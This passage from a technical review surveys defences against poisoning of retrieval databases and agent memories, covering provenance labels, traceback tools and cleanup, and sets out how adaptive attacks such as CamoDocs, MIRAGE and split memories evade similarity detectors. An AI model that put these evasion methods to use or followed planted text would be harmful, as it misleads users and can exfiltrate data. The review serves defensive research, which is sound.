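Signatures can't stop an authorized signer from adding a poisoned document, so RAGShield also compares each new document with those already in the database. It flags a document as a possible contradiction if its similarity to an authoritative document is between 0.55 and 0.92, which should mean the two cover the same subject without being copies. It also flags a document if too few existing documents have a similarity to it of at least 0.75, or if its similarity to the average for its topic is below 0.70.

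Patil tested the system on 500 passages from Natural Questions, with 200 questions and 63 attack documents. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attacker | Attack documents | No defence | Provenance checks only | Content checks only | Full RAGShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 15 | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 10 | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
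| Insider with a valid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden text in a document | 8 | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive attacker with a valid signature | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The adaptive attacker made subtle changes to genuine passages and added fake documents to support them. Provenance checks had no effect on this attack or the insider's, as expected when the signatures are valid. The content checks alone stopped all five attacks.

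The experiment therefore doesn't show that signatures prevented any attack that the content checks would have missed. Patil keeps both because only signatures offer a cryptographic guarantee, which is sensible, but nothing in these tests depended on that guarantee. Similarity checks did best here, but he says attackers will learn to avoid that kind of defence.

The content checks may also do less well in practice. They don't evaluate a document's claims, and their ranges overlap. A new document with a similarity of 0.80 to three authoritative ones counts as both well supported by them and a possible contradiction. Genuine new guidance on an existing subject would often fall in that overlap. Patil reports a false positive rate of 0%, but the only new documents he describes are attacks, and the checks skip passages that were there from the start. Skipping those passages also leaves replaced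 documents unchecked.

The content checks need a mostly clean database to compare with. When Patil poisoned 2% of the database before switching RAGShield on, attack success stayed at 0%. At 5% it rose to 5.7%, and at 10% and above it was 12.9%.

Patil used only 200 questions, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.9%. The attacks were a mild test, because even without a defence they succeeded at most 13% of the time, far below the rates of over 90% that Zou and colleagues reported. Patil simulated important parts of the system. Instead of public-key signatures, the software used a method in which the same secret key creates and checks each signature, so anyone able to check one could also forge one.

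Patil also wrote simplified versions of the rival defences, so his comparison is weak evidence of which defence is stronger. His version of RAGDefender cut the success rates by at most half a percentage point, but it removed texts by their distance from the centre of the results. The version that Kim and colleagues published looks for the most similar pairs, and it did much better in their tests.

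### Labels on an agent's memories

An agent writes its own memory entries from conversations, web pages, tool results and messages from other agents, so the entries have no publisher to sign them. The software that stores an entry can still label it with the channel it came through.

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that records provenance for several agents sharing one store. Each memory has four provenance fields: the agent that created it, the channel, the agent's trust score at the time, and a list of later changes with their times and authors. The channel can be the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools), a command line, a web request, or a message from another agent. If an agent turns out to be compromised, the user can find everything it wrote.

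The trust score rises when an agent writes consistently and falls when it contradicts established memories or writes in sudden bursts. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete. Bhardwaj simulated groups of ten agents with 200 operations each. When one agent wrote poisoned entries from the start, its score ended at 0.048, while the honest agents averaged 0.946. When an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began to contradict established facts, its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249.

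If every contradictory write counted equally against the agent, its trust score would have dropped below 0.3 only after about 76 of the 100 writes. The system would have stored those 76 before blocking the agent, though the labels would make them easy to find and delete. Bhardwaj measured trust scores and didn't test whether poisoned memories changed any agent's behaviour.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, did measure that. Their system, CURATOR, manages the memory of agents that run on small devices such as robots. It labels each memory as external, from a peer or the agent's own, and decides what to keep by scoring its value per byte:

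$$\rho=\frac{V-\lambda H}{b}$$

Here $V$ is the memory's expected usefulness, $H$ is the harm it may do, including a provenance risk between 0 and 1, $b$ is its size in bytes and $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm. Suppose a memory has a value of 0.6, $\lambda$ is 1 and there is no other harm. With a provenance risk of 0.1, the numerator is 0.5. With a risk of 0.9, it is −0.3, and the system would reject the memory despite its apparent usefulness, which matters because attackers write poisoned memories to look useful.

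With four poisoned memories in the store, the attack succeeded 75% of the time when Wu and colleagues left out the provenance risk and never succeeded when they included it. The agent's task accuracy was almost the same in both cases, at 60.4% and 60.5%. They also tested the system on two robot arms and a central computer that shared memories over a wireless link. In that test, including the provenance risk cut the success rate of poison passed between agents from 64% to 3%.

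These are the clearest measured benefits for labelled memories, but they don't come from the channel label alone. The provenance risk combines the label with how often the agent has reinforced the memory across sessions and how closely the memory resembles an injected instruction. Wu and colleagues explain that genuine advice from a peer also comes from outside, and that CURATOR accepts it because it scores low on the other two measures. They didn't test the label alone. A planted sentence that calls a website a reliable source on investments contains no instruction, so a system might have little besides the label to help detect it.

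## The case for tracing back from a wrong answer

Audits, query-time checks and provenance checks all let some poison through, and an operator may learn of it only when someone complains about an answer. Traceback means finding the entries that caused a known wrong answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that operators should prioritise traceback over building more advanced defences, because determined attackers keep getting past those. Tracing can also expose the unreliable source that let the poison in.

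A complaint about a wrong answer makes the search much easier because it gives the investigator a question and a false answer to start from, whereas an auditor has to search millions of entries without knowing what the attacker wanted. Under the two conditions that Zou and colleagues derived, the responsible entry must rank near the top for that question and push the model towards that answer, and few entries do both.

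### How RAGForensics works

RAGForensics, the system that Zhang, Liu and colleagues presented in April 2025, starts from pairs of questions and wrong answers that users have reported. For each pair, it goes through a loop:

1. It searches the database with the reported question and takes the top five texts.
2. It shows a language model the question, the reported answer and one of the texts, and asks whether the text tries to induce that answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the answer is correct, to explain its judgement briefly and to finish with yes or no.
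3. It sets aside every text that gets a yes and searches again without them, so lower-ranked texts move up.
4. It stops when it has found five texts that get a no, and the operator deletes the ones it set aside.

Suppose an attacker has planted seven texts that support a 180-day refund period. The first search returns five of them, and the second returns the other two with three genuine texts. The third returns those three and two more genuine ones, so the loop ends after examining 12 texts. Checking only the first five would have missed the other two poisoned texts, which would move into the top five once those were removed.

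Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They used both versions of PoisonedRAG and an attack that plants instructions, with five planted texts per question and 50 successful attacks for each combination. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine texts it examined. It examines about five genuine texts per complaint, so even at the worst rate it would wrongly delete only about one text for every seven complaints.

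In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues reran RAGForensics with three small open models as judges. It detected 85% to 99% of the PoisonedRAG attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. The method therefore doesn't depend on one commercial model, though a weaker judge can reduce accuracy somewhat.

### What happens when the report is wrong

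RAGForensics doesn't check whether a reported answer is actually wrong. If somebody reports the correct 30-day answer as an error, the judge would probably flag the genuine refund policy, because the policy does induce that answer and the prompt tells the judge to ignore whether the answer is true. The loop would then set aside every text that supports the right answer until it had five that didn't. An attacker could therefore use false reports to delete genuine documents without write access. The operator should have a person confirm that the answer is wrong before deleting anything.

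Honest users also report errors that no attacker caused, since language models make mistakes on their own. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the suspect texts and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the texts probably weren't responsible, and the operator can put them back.

Users don't report some wrong answers, because they believe them or benefit from them. Chen and colleagues built a detector, TRACE, that doesn't rely on reports. Before the model answers, TRACE measures which words in the retrieved texts influence it most, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur across several texts. It needs access to the model's internals. In a balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks but also flagged 13% of clean questions. On 17 clean questions for which at least three genuine texts supported the right answer, the false positive rate was 39%. An alarm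 could prompt an investigation, but too many are false to justify deleting entries automatically.

### How RAGOrigin scores responsibility

Five months later, much of the same team reported another weakness in RAGForensics. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested it on four attacks set up to make a system refuse to answer. The table shows how many poisoned texts RAGForensics missed and how often each attack still worked after the texts it found were removed.

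| Attack | Missed, Natural Questions | Missed, HotpotQA | Still worked, Natural Questions | Still worked, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box (for comparison) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 84% | 68% | 89% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 77% | 78% | 69% |
| Phantom | 79% | 87% | 90% | 74% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 54% | 93% | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues blame the judge. The poisoned texts contain instructions, and these mislead the model that is supposed to assess them.

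RAGOrigin measures each text's influence instead of asking a model to judge it. To decide how far down the search results to look, it first ranks the database by similarity to the reported question, splits the ranking into batches of five texts, and has the language model answer from one batch at a time. It stops when the share of tested batches that reproduce the wrong answer falls to half. If an attacker's five texts fill the first batch, the second batch gives a different answer and the search stops with 10 candidates. If 12 poisoned texts hold the top 12 places, the first three batches reproduce the wrong answer and the next three don't, so the search stops with 30.

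It then gives each candidate text $u$ three scores. $ES$ is the text's similarity to the question. $SC$ measures how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the text, and $GC$ measures how well it can predict the words of the reported answer after reading the text and the question. Each of these two is an average log probability per token. Because the three scores have different scales, RAGOrigin restates each as a number of standard deviations above or below the candidates' average (shown by a bar) and takes the mean:

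$$RS(u)=\frac{\overline{ES}(u)+\overline{SC}(u)+\overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

A genuine refund policy might score 1.0 for similarity, 0.8 for predicting the question and −1.2 for predicting "180 days". Its responsibility score would be the average, 0.2. A planted policy with scores of 1.1, 0.9 and 1.3 would average 1.1. Similarity alone would barely separate the two policies, because their similarity scores differ by only 0.1.

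Finally, K-means splits the candidates into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin flags the group with the higher average. The list of candidates therefore has to be long enough to include genuine texts. When Zhang and colleagues scored only the top five, RAGOrigin missed 48% of the texts from black-box PoisonedRAG, probably because K-means had split five poisoned texts into two groups.

The main tests covered nine attacks on five databases, with five planted texts per question and 100 successful attacks in each case. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine candidates and missed no more than about 1% of the poisoned texts. It did almost as well when users worded the question differently from the attacker, and when ten new relevant texts entered the database after the wrong answer. ContextCite, a general tool for finding which parts of a prompt support an answer, missed 24% to 36%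 of the poisoned texts in Natural Questions. RAGOrigin took about two seconds per complaint, though on a machine with eight GPUs.

These results also assume honest reports, and Zhang and colleagues recommend human review to catch false ones. Because K-means always produces two groups, RAGOrigin will flag some texts even when none are poisoned. To rule out the model's own mistakes, they ask the model the question without any retrieved texts and check whether it gives the same wrong answer. This check identified 97% of the errors in their unpoisoned tests. It can't rule out an outdated but legitimate document, which causes a wrong answer in the same way as a planted one.

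### From an entry to a few characters

Deleting a whole entry can be wasteful. If someone edits one number in a genuine page of refund rules, the rest of the page is still useful. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, May 2026) narrows the search to the characters responsible for the wrong answer.

The RAGCharacter method requires the system to log every full prompt and the position of each retrieved text in it. After a complaint, RAGCharacter takes the logged prompt, hides part of it and runs the model again to see whether the wrong answer disappears. As a shortcut, it first hides the wrong answer in the highest-ranked text that contains it. If that fails, it hides up to five chunks, one at a time, and picks the one that weakens the error most when hidden. Within that chunk it tries up to five sentences and then up to 12 shorter phrases. It then repeatedly halves the best candidate, stopping after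 six rounds or at four characters. If the error persists, it keeps that text hidden and starts again, for up to three passes in total.

Cui and Liu scored the result by overlap, which is the number of characters shared by the reported span $A$ and the true span $B$, divided by the number that either covers:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If the method reports 20 characters, the true span has 25, and the two share 18, the overlap is 18/27 ≈ 0.67. In tests with five attacks and six language models, average overlap ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 on Natural Questions, depending on the attack, and from 0.67 to 0.94 on MS MARCO. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored below 0.25, but they flag whole texts, so a high score was unlikely. Versions that Cui and Liu adapted to report spans scored between 0.19 and 0.81.

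The high scores need qualification. When the text contains the wrong answer verbatim, Cui and Liu scored that exact match, so the test favours attacks that state the false answer outright, as they acknowledge. They also included only cases in which the model repeated a planted claim. With GPT-5 mini, the newest OpenAI model they tried, those were at most about 10% of the questions, because it usually declined to answer. The method also assumes that reports are honest, and it looks for one or a few continuous spans, so it may miss a falsehood spread across several documents.

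### Which entry, and who inserted it

RAGForensics, RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter can identify the text behind an answer, but identifying who put it there requires a provenance record. A hypothetical incident involving entry refunds-0047 from the earlier example shows how an investigator can use both.

On 17 August, a customer asks for a refund 95 days after a purchase because the company's assistant had said the limit was 180 days. The customer had no reason to doubt that answer, but the refunds clerk checks with the policy's owner, confirms that the limit is still 30 days, and reports the wrong answer.

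The investigator opens the logged prompt and finds five entries. Four concern returns but don't mention 180 days, and the fifth, refunds-0047, has a sentence giving the 180-day limit. When the investigator hides that sentence and runs the prompt again, the assistant answers 30 days. A further search without refunds-0047 finds no other entry that supports the false rule, so that entry alone explains the answer.

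The entry's record shows that the account temp-17 wrote it at 21:40 UTC on 3 August. The investigator searches for everything else temp-17 has written and finds 61 entries since June, four of them from that same hour.

| Time (UTC) | Entry | Content | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:40 | refunds-0047 | Refunds available for 180 days | False |
| 21:43 | returns-0112 | Opening hours of the returns warehouse | Correct |
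| 21:46 | suppliers-0031 | New bank details for paying a supplier | False |
| 21:49 | warranty-0008 | Warranty extended to ten years | False |

The other 57 entries turn out to be correct. Deleting everything from the account would have removed 58 good entries to get rid of three bad ones.

Traceback alone would have stopped at refunds-0047, because nobody had yet complained about suppliers or warranties and searches about refunds don't return the entries on those topics. With only the provenance records, the investigator would have had no reason to examine temp-17 before any other account. The records can also clear someone of suspicion. If refunds-0047 had come from the official policy library in 2024, it would probably have been an old rule that nobody had withdrawn. The records identify only an account, so the investigator still has to find out whether its owner wrote the entries or somebody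 else used the login.

### Removing the copies

Deleting the three entries isn't enough, because other parts of the system may hold copies. The uploaded file may have produced several overlapping chunks. A cache may still contain the 180-day answer and return it without searching the database. An agent may have copied the rule into its memory, or a program may have included it in a summary of customer policies.

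The investigator should first exclude the suspect entries from search and save the logs. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining suspect material and recording what came from it before deleting anything, so that the repair doesn't destroy the evidence.

Cached answers are fairly easy to deal with if the system records which documents each one used. *FinCacheServe* (2026) describes a cache with an index from every document to the answers that depend on it. When a document changes, the cache discards those answers and keeps the rest.

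Summaries and inferred facts are harder to trace because a single sentence may draw on several sources. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) measured this problem in a knowledge graph, a network of facts that a language model had extracted from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from retracted papers. Before any cleanup, 32.2% of test queries returned at least one item that the remaining papers did not support. Deleting the facts extracted directly from the retracted papers reduced that only to 28.0%, because most of the contamination was in summaries and inferred links.

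Choudhary's remedy is to have the model write a "receipt" whenever it creates an item, listing the sets of evidence that would each be enough to support it. If document A is deleted, a summary that document B could support alone is kept, but one that needs both is removed. Checking the receipts after a deletion took at most 21 milliseconds. But the model's receipts for whole summaries were wrong about two thirds of the time, and the error nearly always meant keeping text that should have been removed. Receipts for individual sentences were right 88% to 100% of the time.

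An operator can also rebuild the summaries from the documents that remain. That removes the contamination, but comparing the old and new versions is a poor way to check that the cleanup worked. Two builds of Choudhary's graph from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

*Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) describes a graph-based RAG system that avoids the problem by never asking a model to merge text from different passages, so it can recalculate everything affected by a deletion using fixed rules. Deleting 10% of a collection of 11,402 passages took 14 seconds and produced the same graph as rebuilding it without them. LightRAG, which merges descriptions, took 3.7 hours and 2,187 model calls. Only five of the 17 open-source graph systems Allu reviewed could delete a document. Lightfoot also deletes the query log lines that cite a deleted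 document. This suits a privacy request, but in a poisoning case it would erase evidence unless the investigator had saved a copy.

Cleaning up an agent's memory carries the opposite risk of removing too much. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested repairs after successful attacks on agents' memories and found that 30.2% of them removed the poison but failed to keep the genuine memories the agent needed. In *memorywire* (2026), no automatic method tested could remove an instruction hidden inside a legitimate memory without destroying the genuine content. The paper's recovery tool sets such memories aside for a person to review.

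Even removing every poisoned entry may not restore the right answer. After Zhang, Liu and colleagues deleted the texts that RAGForensics had found, the attacks succeeded at most 12% of the time, but the system answered correctly only 40% to 84% of the time. They raised this to between 96% and 100% by adding a short correct passage for each question. They marked the passage with a special tag, told the model to prefer text with that tag, and stored the question as an entry that leads the search to the passage. To do this, the operator has to know the right answer, and must keep the tag secret or strip it from incoming documents so that an attacker can't use it on the next poisoned entry.

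## Can an attacker avoid an unusual similarity pattern?

Nearly all the poison in the tests so far came from attackers who made no effort to hide it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the poison to avoid it. Jin and colleagues accept that such an attacker can get past CleanBase, which looks for groups of entries that are too alike, but argue that doing so weakens the attack. Fewer planted texts, or texts that differ more, are less likely to fill the prompt and change the answer.

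Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, trace the unusual similarity pattern to earlier attackers' habit of pasting the target question into every planted text. They argue that an attacker who stops doing this can make the texts less similar to one another and still succeed.

A detector is useful if it greatly reduces an attacker's success from what the same attacker could have achieved without it, even if it misses most poisoned texts. Its miss rate can't settle this disagreement, because a poisoned text that passes the detector does no harm if it doesn't influence any model's answer.

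### How alike planted texts have to be

There is a geometrical reason to expect a trade-off. The search returns a planted text only if it is close to the question, and several texts that are close to the same question can't be very far from one another. If $m$ texts each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with the question, the average similarity $\bar s$ between pairs of them has a lower limit:

$$\bar s\ \ge\ \frac{mc^2-1}{m-1}$$

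If five texts each have a similarity of 0.94 to the question, their average similarity to each other must be at least 0.85, CleanBase's cut-off in the example of the refund and travel policies. If each text's similarity to the question is 0.5, that average could be as low as 0.06.

An attacker rarely needs a score of 0.94, because a planted text only has to outrank the genuine ones. In the medical databases that Xian and colleagues tested with Contriever, the closest genuine passages scored about 0.34, so planted texts can rank near the top with very little resemblance to each other. The need to convey the same message probably limits the attacker more, since five passages that give the same false answer to the same question share much of their meaning. The formula doesn't account for this shared meaning, so only experiments can measure the trade-off between repeating the false answer and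 keeping the texts dissimilar.

### CleanBase against attackers who adapt

Jin and colleagues tried two ways of making PoisonedRAG's texts less alike. In the black-box test, the attacker knows how CleanBase works but not its settings, and uses GPT-4o-mini to make the wording of the texts as different as possible while keeping their meaning. In the white-box test, the attacker knows every setting and optimises the texts to stay close to the question but far from each other.

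The table shows attack success rates and the share of poisoned texts that CleanBase missed. In the "no detector" columns, the first figure is for the ordinary attack and the second is for the adapted attack. ArguAna is a collection of debating arguments, and SciFact is a collection of scientific abstracts.

| Database | Reworded, no detector | Reworded, CleanBase running | Reworded, missed | Optimised, no detector | Optimised, CleanBase running | Optimised, missed |
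|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 95% → 87% | 52% | 41% | 90% → 60% | 57% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 93% → 94% | 23% | 10% | 95% → 77% | 77% | 100% |
| FiQA | 42% → 38% | 19% | 32% | 46% → 37% | 33% | 96% |
| ArguAna | 13% → 11% | 6% | 5% | 8% → 6% | 7% | 93% |
| SciFact | 60% → 34% | 12% | 1% | 37% → 32% | 31% | 88% |
| FEVER | 13% → 17% | 8% | 33% | 17% → 20% | 19% | 100% |
| Average | 53% → 47% | 20% | 20% | 49% → 39% | 37% | 96% |

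Rewording raised CleanBase's average miss rate from about 6% to 20%, but CleanBase still cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 20%, so the defenders' argument holds up reasonably well. Rewording still helped the attacker, because the ordinary black-box texts succeeded only 8% of the time on average against CleanBase.

CleanBase missed 96% of the optimised texts, and using it lowered the attack's success rate only from 39% to 37%. Adapting the attack to evade CleanBase had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 49% to 39%. Together, these effects reduced the success rate by 11.5 percentage points, about a quarter of its original value. An attack adapted with full knowledge of the system can therefore remain mostly effective.

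Optimising the texts also weakened the attack much more on some databases than on others. On Natural Questions, the optimised texts filled only 53% of the places in the prompts, compared with 97% for the ordinary ones, and success fell by 30 points even without CleanBase. The ordinary white-box attack still succeeded 73% of the time there with CleanBase running, so the attacker would have done better not to adapt. On HotpotQA, with CleanBase running, the ordinary attack succeeded 28% of the time and the optimised one 77%. An attacker who picks the better method for each database therefore succeeds 73% of the time on Natural Questions and 77% on HotpotQA, compared with 90% and 95% with no detector. On ArguAna and FEVER, the attack rarely worked in any form, so including them lowers the averages but shows little about evasion.

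The white-box attacker had an unusual advantage because the system used the same embedding model, Contriever-msmarco, for searches and for the audit, so the attacker could optimise against the audit model directly. An operator could audit with a different model and keep its identity secret, but Jin and colleagues didn't test this. The black-box attacker was limited by its use of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A newer model could probably write more varied texts.

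Planting only two texts is a simpler way to evade CleanBase, since two texts can't form a clique. On FiQA, cutting the number of black-box texts from five to two lowered the attack's success rate without a detector from 42% to 29%, and CleanBase didn't reduce it further. That is still higher than the 19% success rate of five reworded texts on the same database with CleanBase running, and planting two plain texts takes no special skill.

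Jin and colleagues regard the results as evidence that CleanBase is robust, but they say it offers no provable security and may be vulnerable to stronger adaptive attacks. Their error bounds don't rule out such attacks, because an attacker controls both the number of planted texts and how similar they are. They suggest looking for groups in which most pairs of entries are linked, rather than requiring every pair to be linked. This might catch more reworded poisoned texts but could also flag more genuine entries.

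### GuardRAG against attackers who adapt

GuardRAG removes the most suspicious group of close texts from the results for each query. Jiao and colleagues tested two adaptations on HotpotQA, using Llama-2-13B and five poisoned texts per question.

| Attack | Success, no detector | Success, GuardRAG running | Poisoned texts removed | Correct answers with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary black-box PoisonedRAG | 77% | 6% | 100% | 88% |
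| Texts split into groups of three and two | 76% | 6% | 99% | 88% |
| Texts chosen using GuardRAG's feedback | 77% | 23% | 72% | 64% |

Splitting the poisoned texts into two groups with different meanings didn't help the attacker. GuardRAG removes only one group, yet it removed 99% of the poison, so it must usually have put all five texts in the same group. Texts about the same question with the same false answer were apparently still close enough to be grouped together.

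The attacker with feedback could choose five texts from a pool of 15, which raised the attack's success rate against GuardRAG from 6% to 23%. Without a detector, the chosen texts succeeded 77% of the time, the same rate as the ordinary ones. Choosing texts to evade detection therefore did not weaken the attack, contrary to the defenders' argument. GuardRAG was still useful because it caught most of the chosen texts. However, a pool of 15 is small, and an attacker with a larger one might find texts that are harder to group.

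In both tests the attacker planted five texts, so neither covers GuardRAG's weakness against one or two.

### Camouflaged texts

CamoDocs, published in August 2026, leaves the target question out of its planted texts and mixes the false claim with harmless material on the same subject. It also alters some of the harmless wording to spread the texts' embeddings apart. Jung and colleagues planted ten such texts per question and tested seven defences. Two of these, TrustRAG and Isolation Forest, examine the embeddings of retrieved texts. TrustRAG combines clustering with the language model's own knowledge, while Isolation Forest is a general method for finding unusual data points.

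They also tested a version with the target question pasted in front of each camouflaged text. The table gives attack success rates with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Database | Attack | Isolation Forest running | TrustRAG running |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 8% |
| HotpotQA | CamoDocs | 76% | 29% |
| HotpotQA | CamoDocs plus question | 76% | 10% |
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 65% | 6% |
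| Natural Questions | CamoDocs | 42% | 9% |
| Natural Questions | CamoDocs plus question | 71% | 9% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 59% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | CamoDocs | 25% | 16% |
| MS MARCO | CamoDocs plus question | 70% | 18% |

The two versions of CamoDocs differ only in whether they include the pasted question, so comparing them shows the effect of leaving it out. On HotpotQA, leaving it out did not lower the attack's success rate against Isolation Forest and almost tripled it against TrustRAG. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, leaving it out lowered the success rate by 30 to 45 percentage points against Isolation Forest and did not meaningfully raise it against TrustRAG. Results were much the same with two other open models, Qwen3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. The critics' claim that an attack can avoid the unusual similarity pattern and remain effective is therefore well supported on HotpotQA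 but not on the other two databases.

An attacker still has a good reason to leave the user's question out of the poisoned text. A simple check for texts that contain the question limited every attack that included it to a success rate of 12% or less, but CamoDocs succeeded 75% of the time against the same check on HotpotQA.

Keeping the embedding model secret gave only partial protection. Jung and colleagues used ANCE to spread the texts apart, while the target systems searched with other models. On HotpotQA with TrustRAG running, the attack succeeded 29% of the time when the system searched with Contriever and 21% when it used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. The answering model made a bigger difference, since with Contriever and TrustRAG, GPT-5.4-mini gave the attacker's answer 24% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 8% of the time.

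Jung and colleagues tested CamoDocs on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, so that TrustRAG could not benefit from the language model's own knowledge. With TrustRAG running, CamoDocs succeeded 23% of the time, and only 9% of the answers were correct.

Their main comparison didn't include CleanBase or GuardRAG, but CleanBase might catch these texts. The camouflaged texts for a question still had an average cosine similarity of about 0.84 with one another under the embedding model that TrustRAG uses for clustering. Changing the same number of words at random gave about 0.90, so the optimisation had a modest effect. Whether 0.84 exceeds CleanBase's cut-off depends on the database and the audit's embedding model.

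Camouflage also makes the text stranger. One sample mentions a "newer Skype album that features Bit bashing". A check for improbable wording failed against PoisonedRAG's fluent paragraphs. It might work better against camouflaged text, but it wasn't among the seven defences.

### Attacks with a single text

Jung and colleagues compared planting one text with planting ten, using CorruptRAG, an attack that normally plants a single text per question. On HotpotQA with the TrustRAG detector running, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with one text but only 8% with ten, because the extra texts formed a cluster. On FiQA without a detector, however, planting more texts made the attack stronger.

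*One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that makes a single text persuasive enough to override correct documents. Its tests predate the detectors CleanBase and GuardRAG, which appeared in 2026 and whose own tests didn't include AuthChain. A lone text should normally pass both. TrustRAG stopped most attacks that used one ordinary PoisonedRAG text, mainly by using the language model's own knowledge. A text written to override that knowledge might do better.

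AuthChain's attacker still has to know the target question. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its attacker starts from a genuine document, changes a fact in it and writes one fluent text designed to match the many ways users might ask about that fact. The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, using Qwen3-Embedding-8B for the search and GPT-4o mini for the answers, without using the test questions to prepare the attack.

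Chen and colleagues report the share of false answers only for trials in which the search returned the planted text. Multiplying that share by the retrieval rate gives the overall success rate.

| Collection | Search returned MIRAGE's text | False answers when it did | MIRAGE overall | PoisonedRAG overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical papers) | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% | 39.2% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 83.3% |
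| TiEBe (world events) | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 54.3% |

In all three collections, the text without a pasted question was also more effective. This is good evidence against a general trade-off between stealth and effectiveness, although the comparison put PoisonedRAG at a disadvantage because it had only one text instead of five and relied on guessed questions. MIRAGE's overall success fell to between 16% and 19% when one text had to mislead users about any of the facts in a document.

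In their main defence tests, Chen and colleagues tried checking for unnatural wording, using a language model as a detector, rewording the question or the retrieved texts, and retrieving more texts. GPT-4o mini detected only 2.6% of the planted texts. Retrieving 20 texts instead of five made the search return the planted text more often, but the share of those cases that led to a false answer fell from 78% to 63%. On BioASQ, the attack's overall success rate stayed at about 60%.

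None of those tests used a similarity detector. CleanBase would probably miss MIRAGE's text for the same reason that it misses AuthChain's. However, MIRAGE's text begins as a rewrite of a genuine document, so the two may be very similar. If the database also holds a second version of the genuine document, the three could form a clique, and CleanBase would then delete both genuine versions along with the poison. Counting how often each entry appears in search results is unlikely to help, because the planted text appears for questions about its subject, just as the original does.

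### Memories that are harmful only together

An attacker can poison an agent's memory with entries that don't look false or dangerous individually. For example, one entry records that a company has two systems for releasing software, another records that the new system is faster, and a third gives an address for the new system that belongs to the attacker. An agent that retrieves all three may send the company's software to the attacker. The entries concern the same subject but give different information, so they needn't be near-copies of each other.

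In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in July 2026 with 1,227 cases and ten language models, including GPT-5. They compared it with single harmful memories and with dormant ones, which have no effect until a particular task comes up. The table shows how often the agent behaved as the attacker wanted.

| Defence | One harmful memory | Harmful only together | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
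| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Filter for unusually novel memories | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Consistency check before storage | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model as judge before storage | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Several defences combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks on individual memories miss some attacks because the harm appears only after the agent combines the memories or meets the trigger. The results of their consistency check fit that conclusion, since the check stopped most single harmful memories but did much less against the other two forms.

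The novelty filter, the check closest to a similarity detector, is an exception. It barely affected single harmful memories but more than halved the success of those that were harmful only together, probably because a split attack fails if the filter catches any essential piece. With checks before storage in place, 39% of the split attacks got into memory, but their pieces were not all retrieved together. Attackers therefore face a trade-off as defenders do, since splitting the poison hides it from some checks but makes the attack more fragile.

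The comparison didn't include CleanBase, GuardRAG, TrustRAG or a hub scanner. CleanBase could in principle link three such memories if they used very similar wording, but it would then also link three genuine notes about the same project.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies tested CleanBase or GuardRAG against CamoDocs, AuthChain, MIRAGE or the split memories. The adaptive tests of the two detectors also used Llama 2 models, which date from 2023. Newer models may be harder to mislead, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was with TrustRAG running, but they can also write more varied and persuasive poisoned text, so the results could change in either direction.

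A decisive experiment would use a database of millions of entries, with several correct texts for each target question. Current language models would write the poison and answer the questions, and current embedding models would run the search and the audit. The attacker would know the audit's embedding model in some runs and have to guess it in others. Researchers would test attacks with one, two and five planted texts and count the most successful result, because a real attacker can choose how many to plant.

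If the defenders are right, the best attack should succeed far less often with the detector running than without it. In tests so far on HotpotQA with Llama 2 models, the highest attack success rate fell from 95% to 77% with CleanBase and from 77% to 23% with GuardRAG. But GuardRAG's attacker always planted five texts, and a single persuasive text might close much of that 54-point gap.

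## Can provenance records be trusted?

An operator can use a provenance record to check that an entry's text hasn't changed, by hashing it again, and that it came from the named source, by verifying a signature. Neither check shows whether the text is true. If a finance manager signs a refund policy that wrongly allows 180 days instead of 30, the policy will pass both checks for as long as it stays in the database.

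A valid C2PA provenance record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by a trusted party, but C2PA doesn't judge whether the signer's statements about origin are true.

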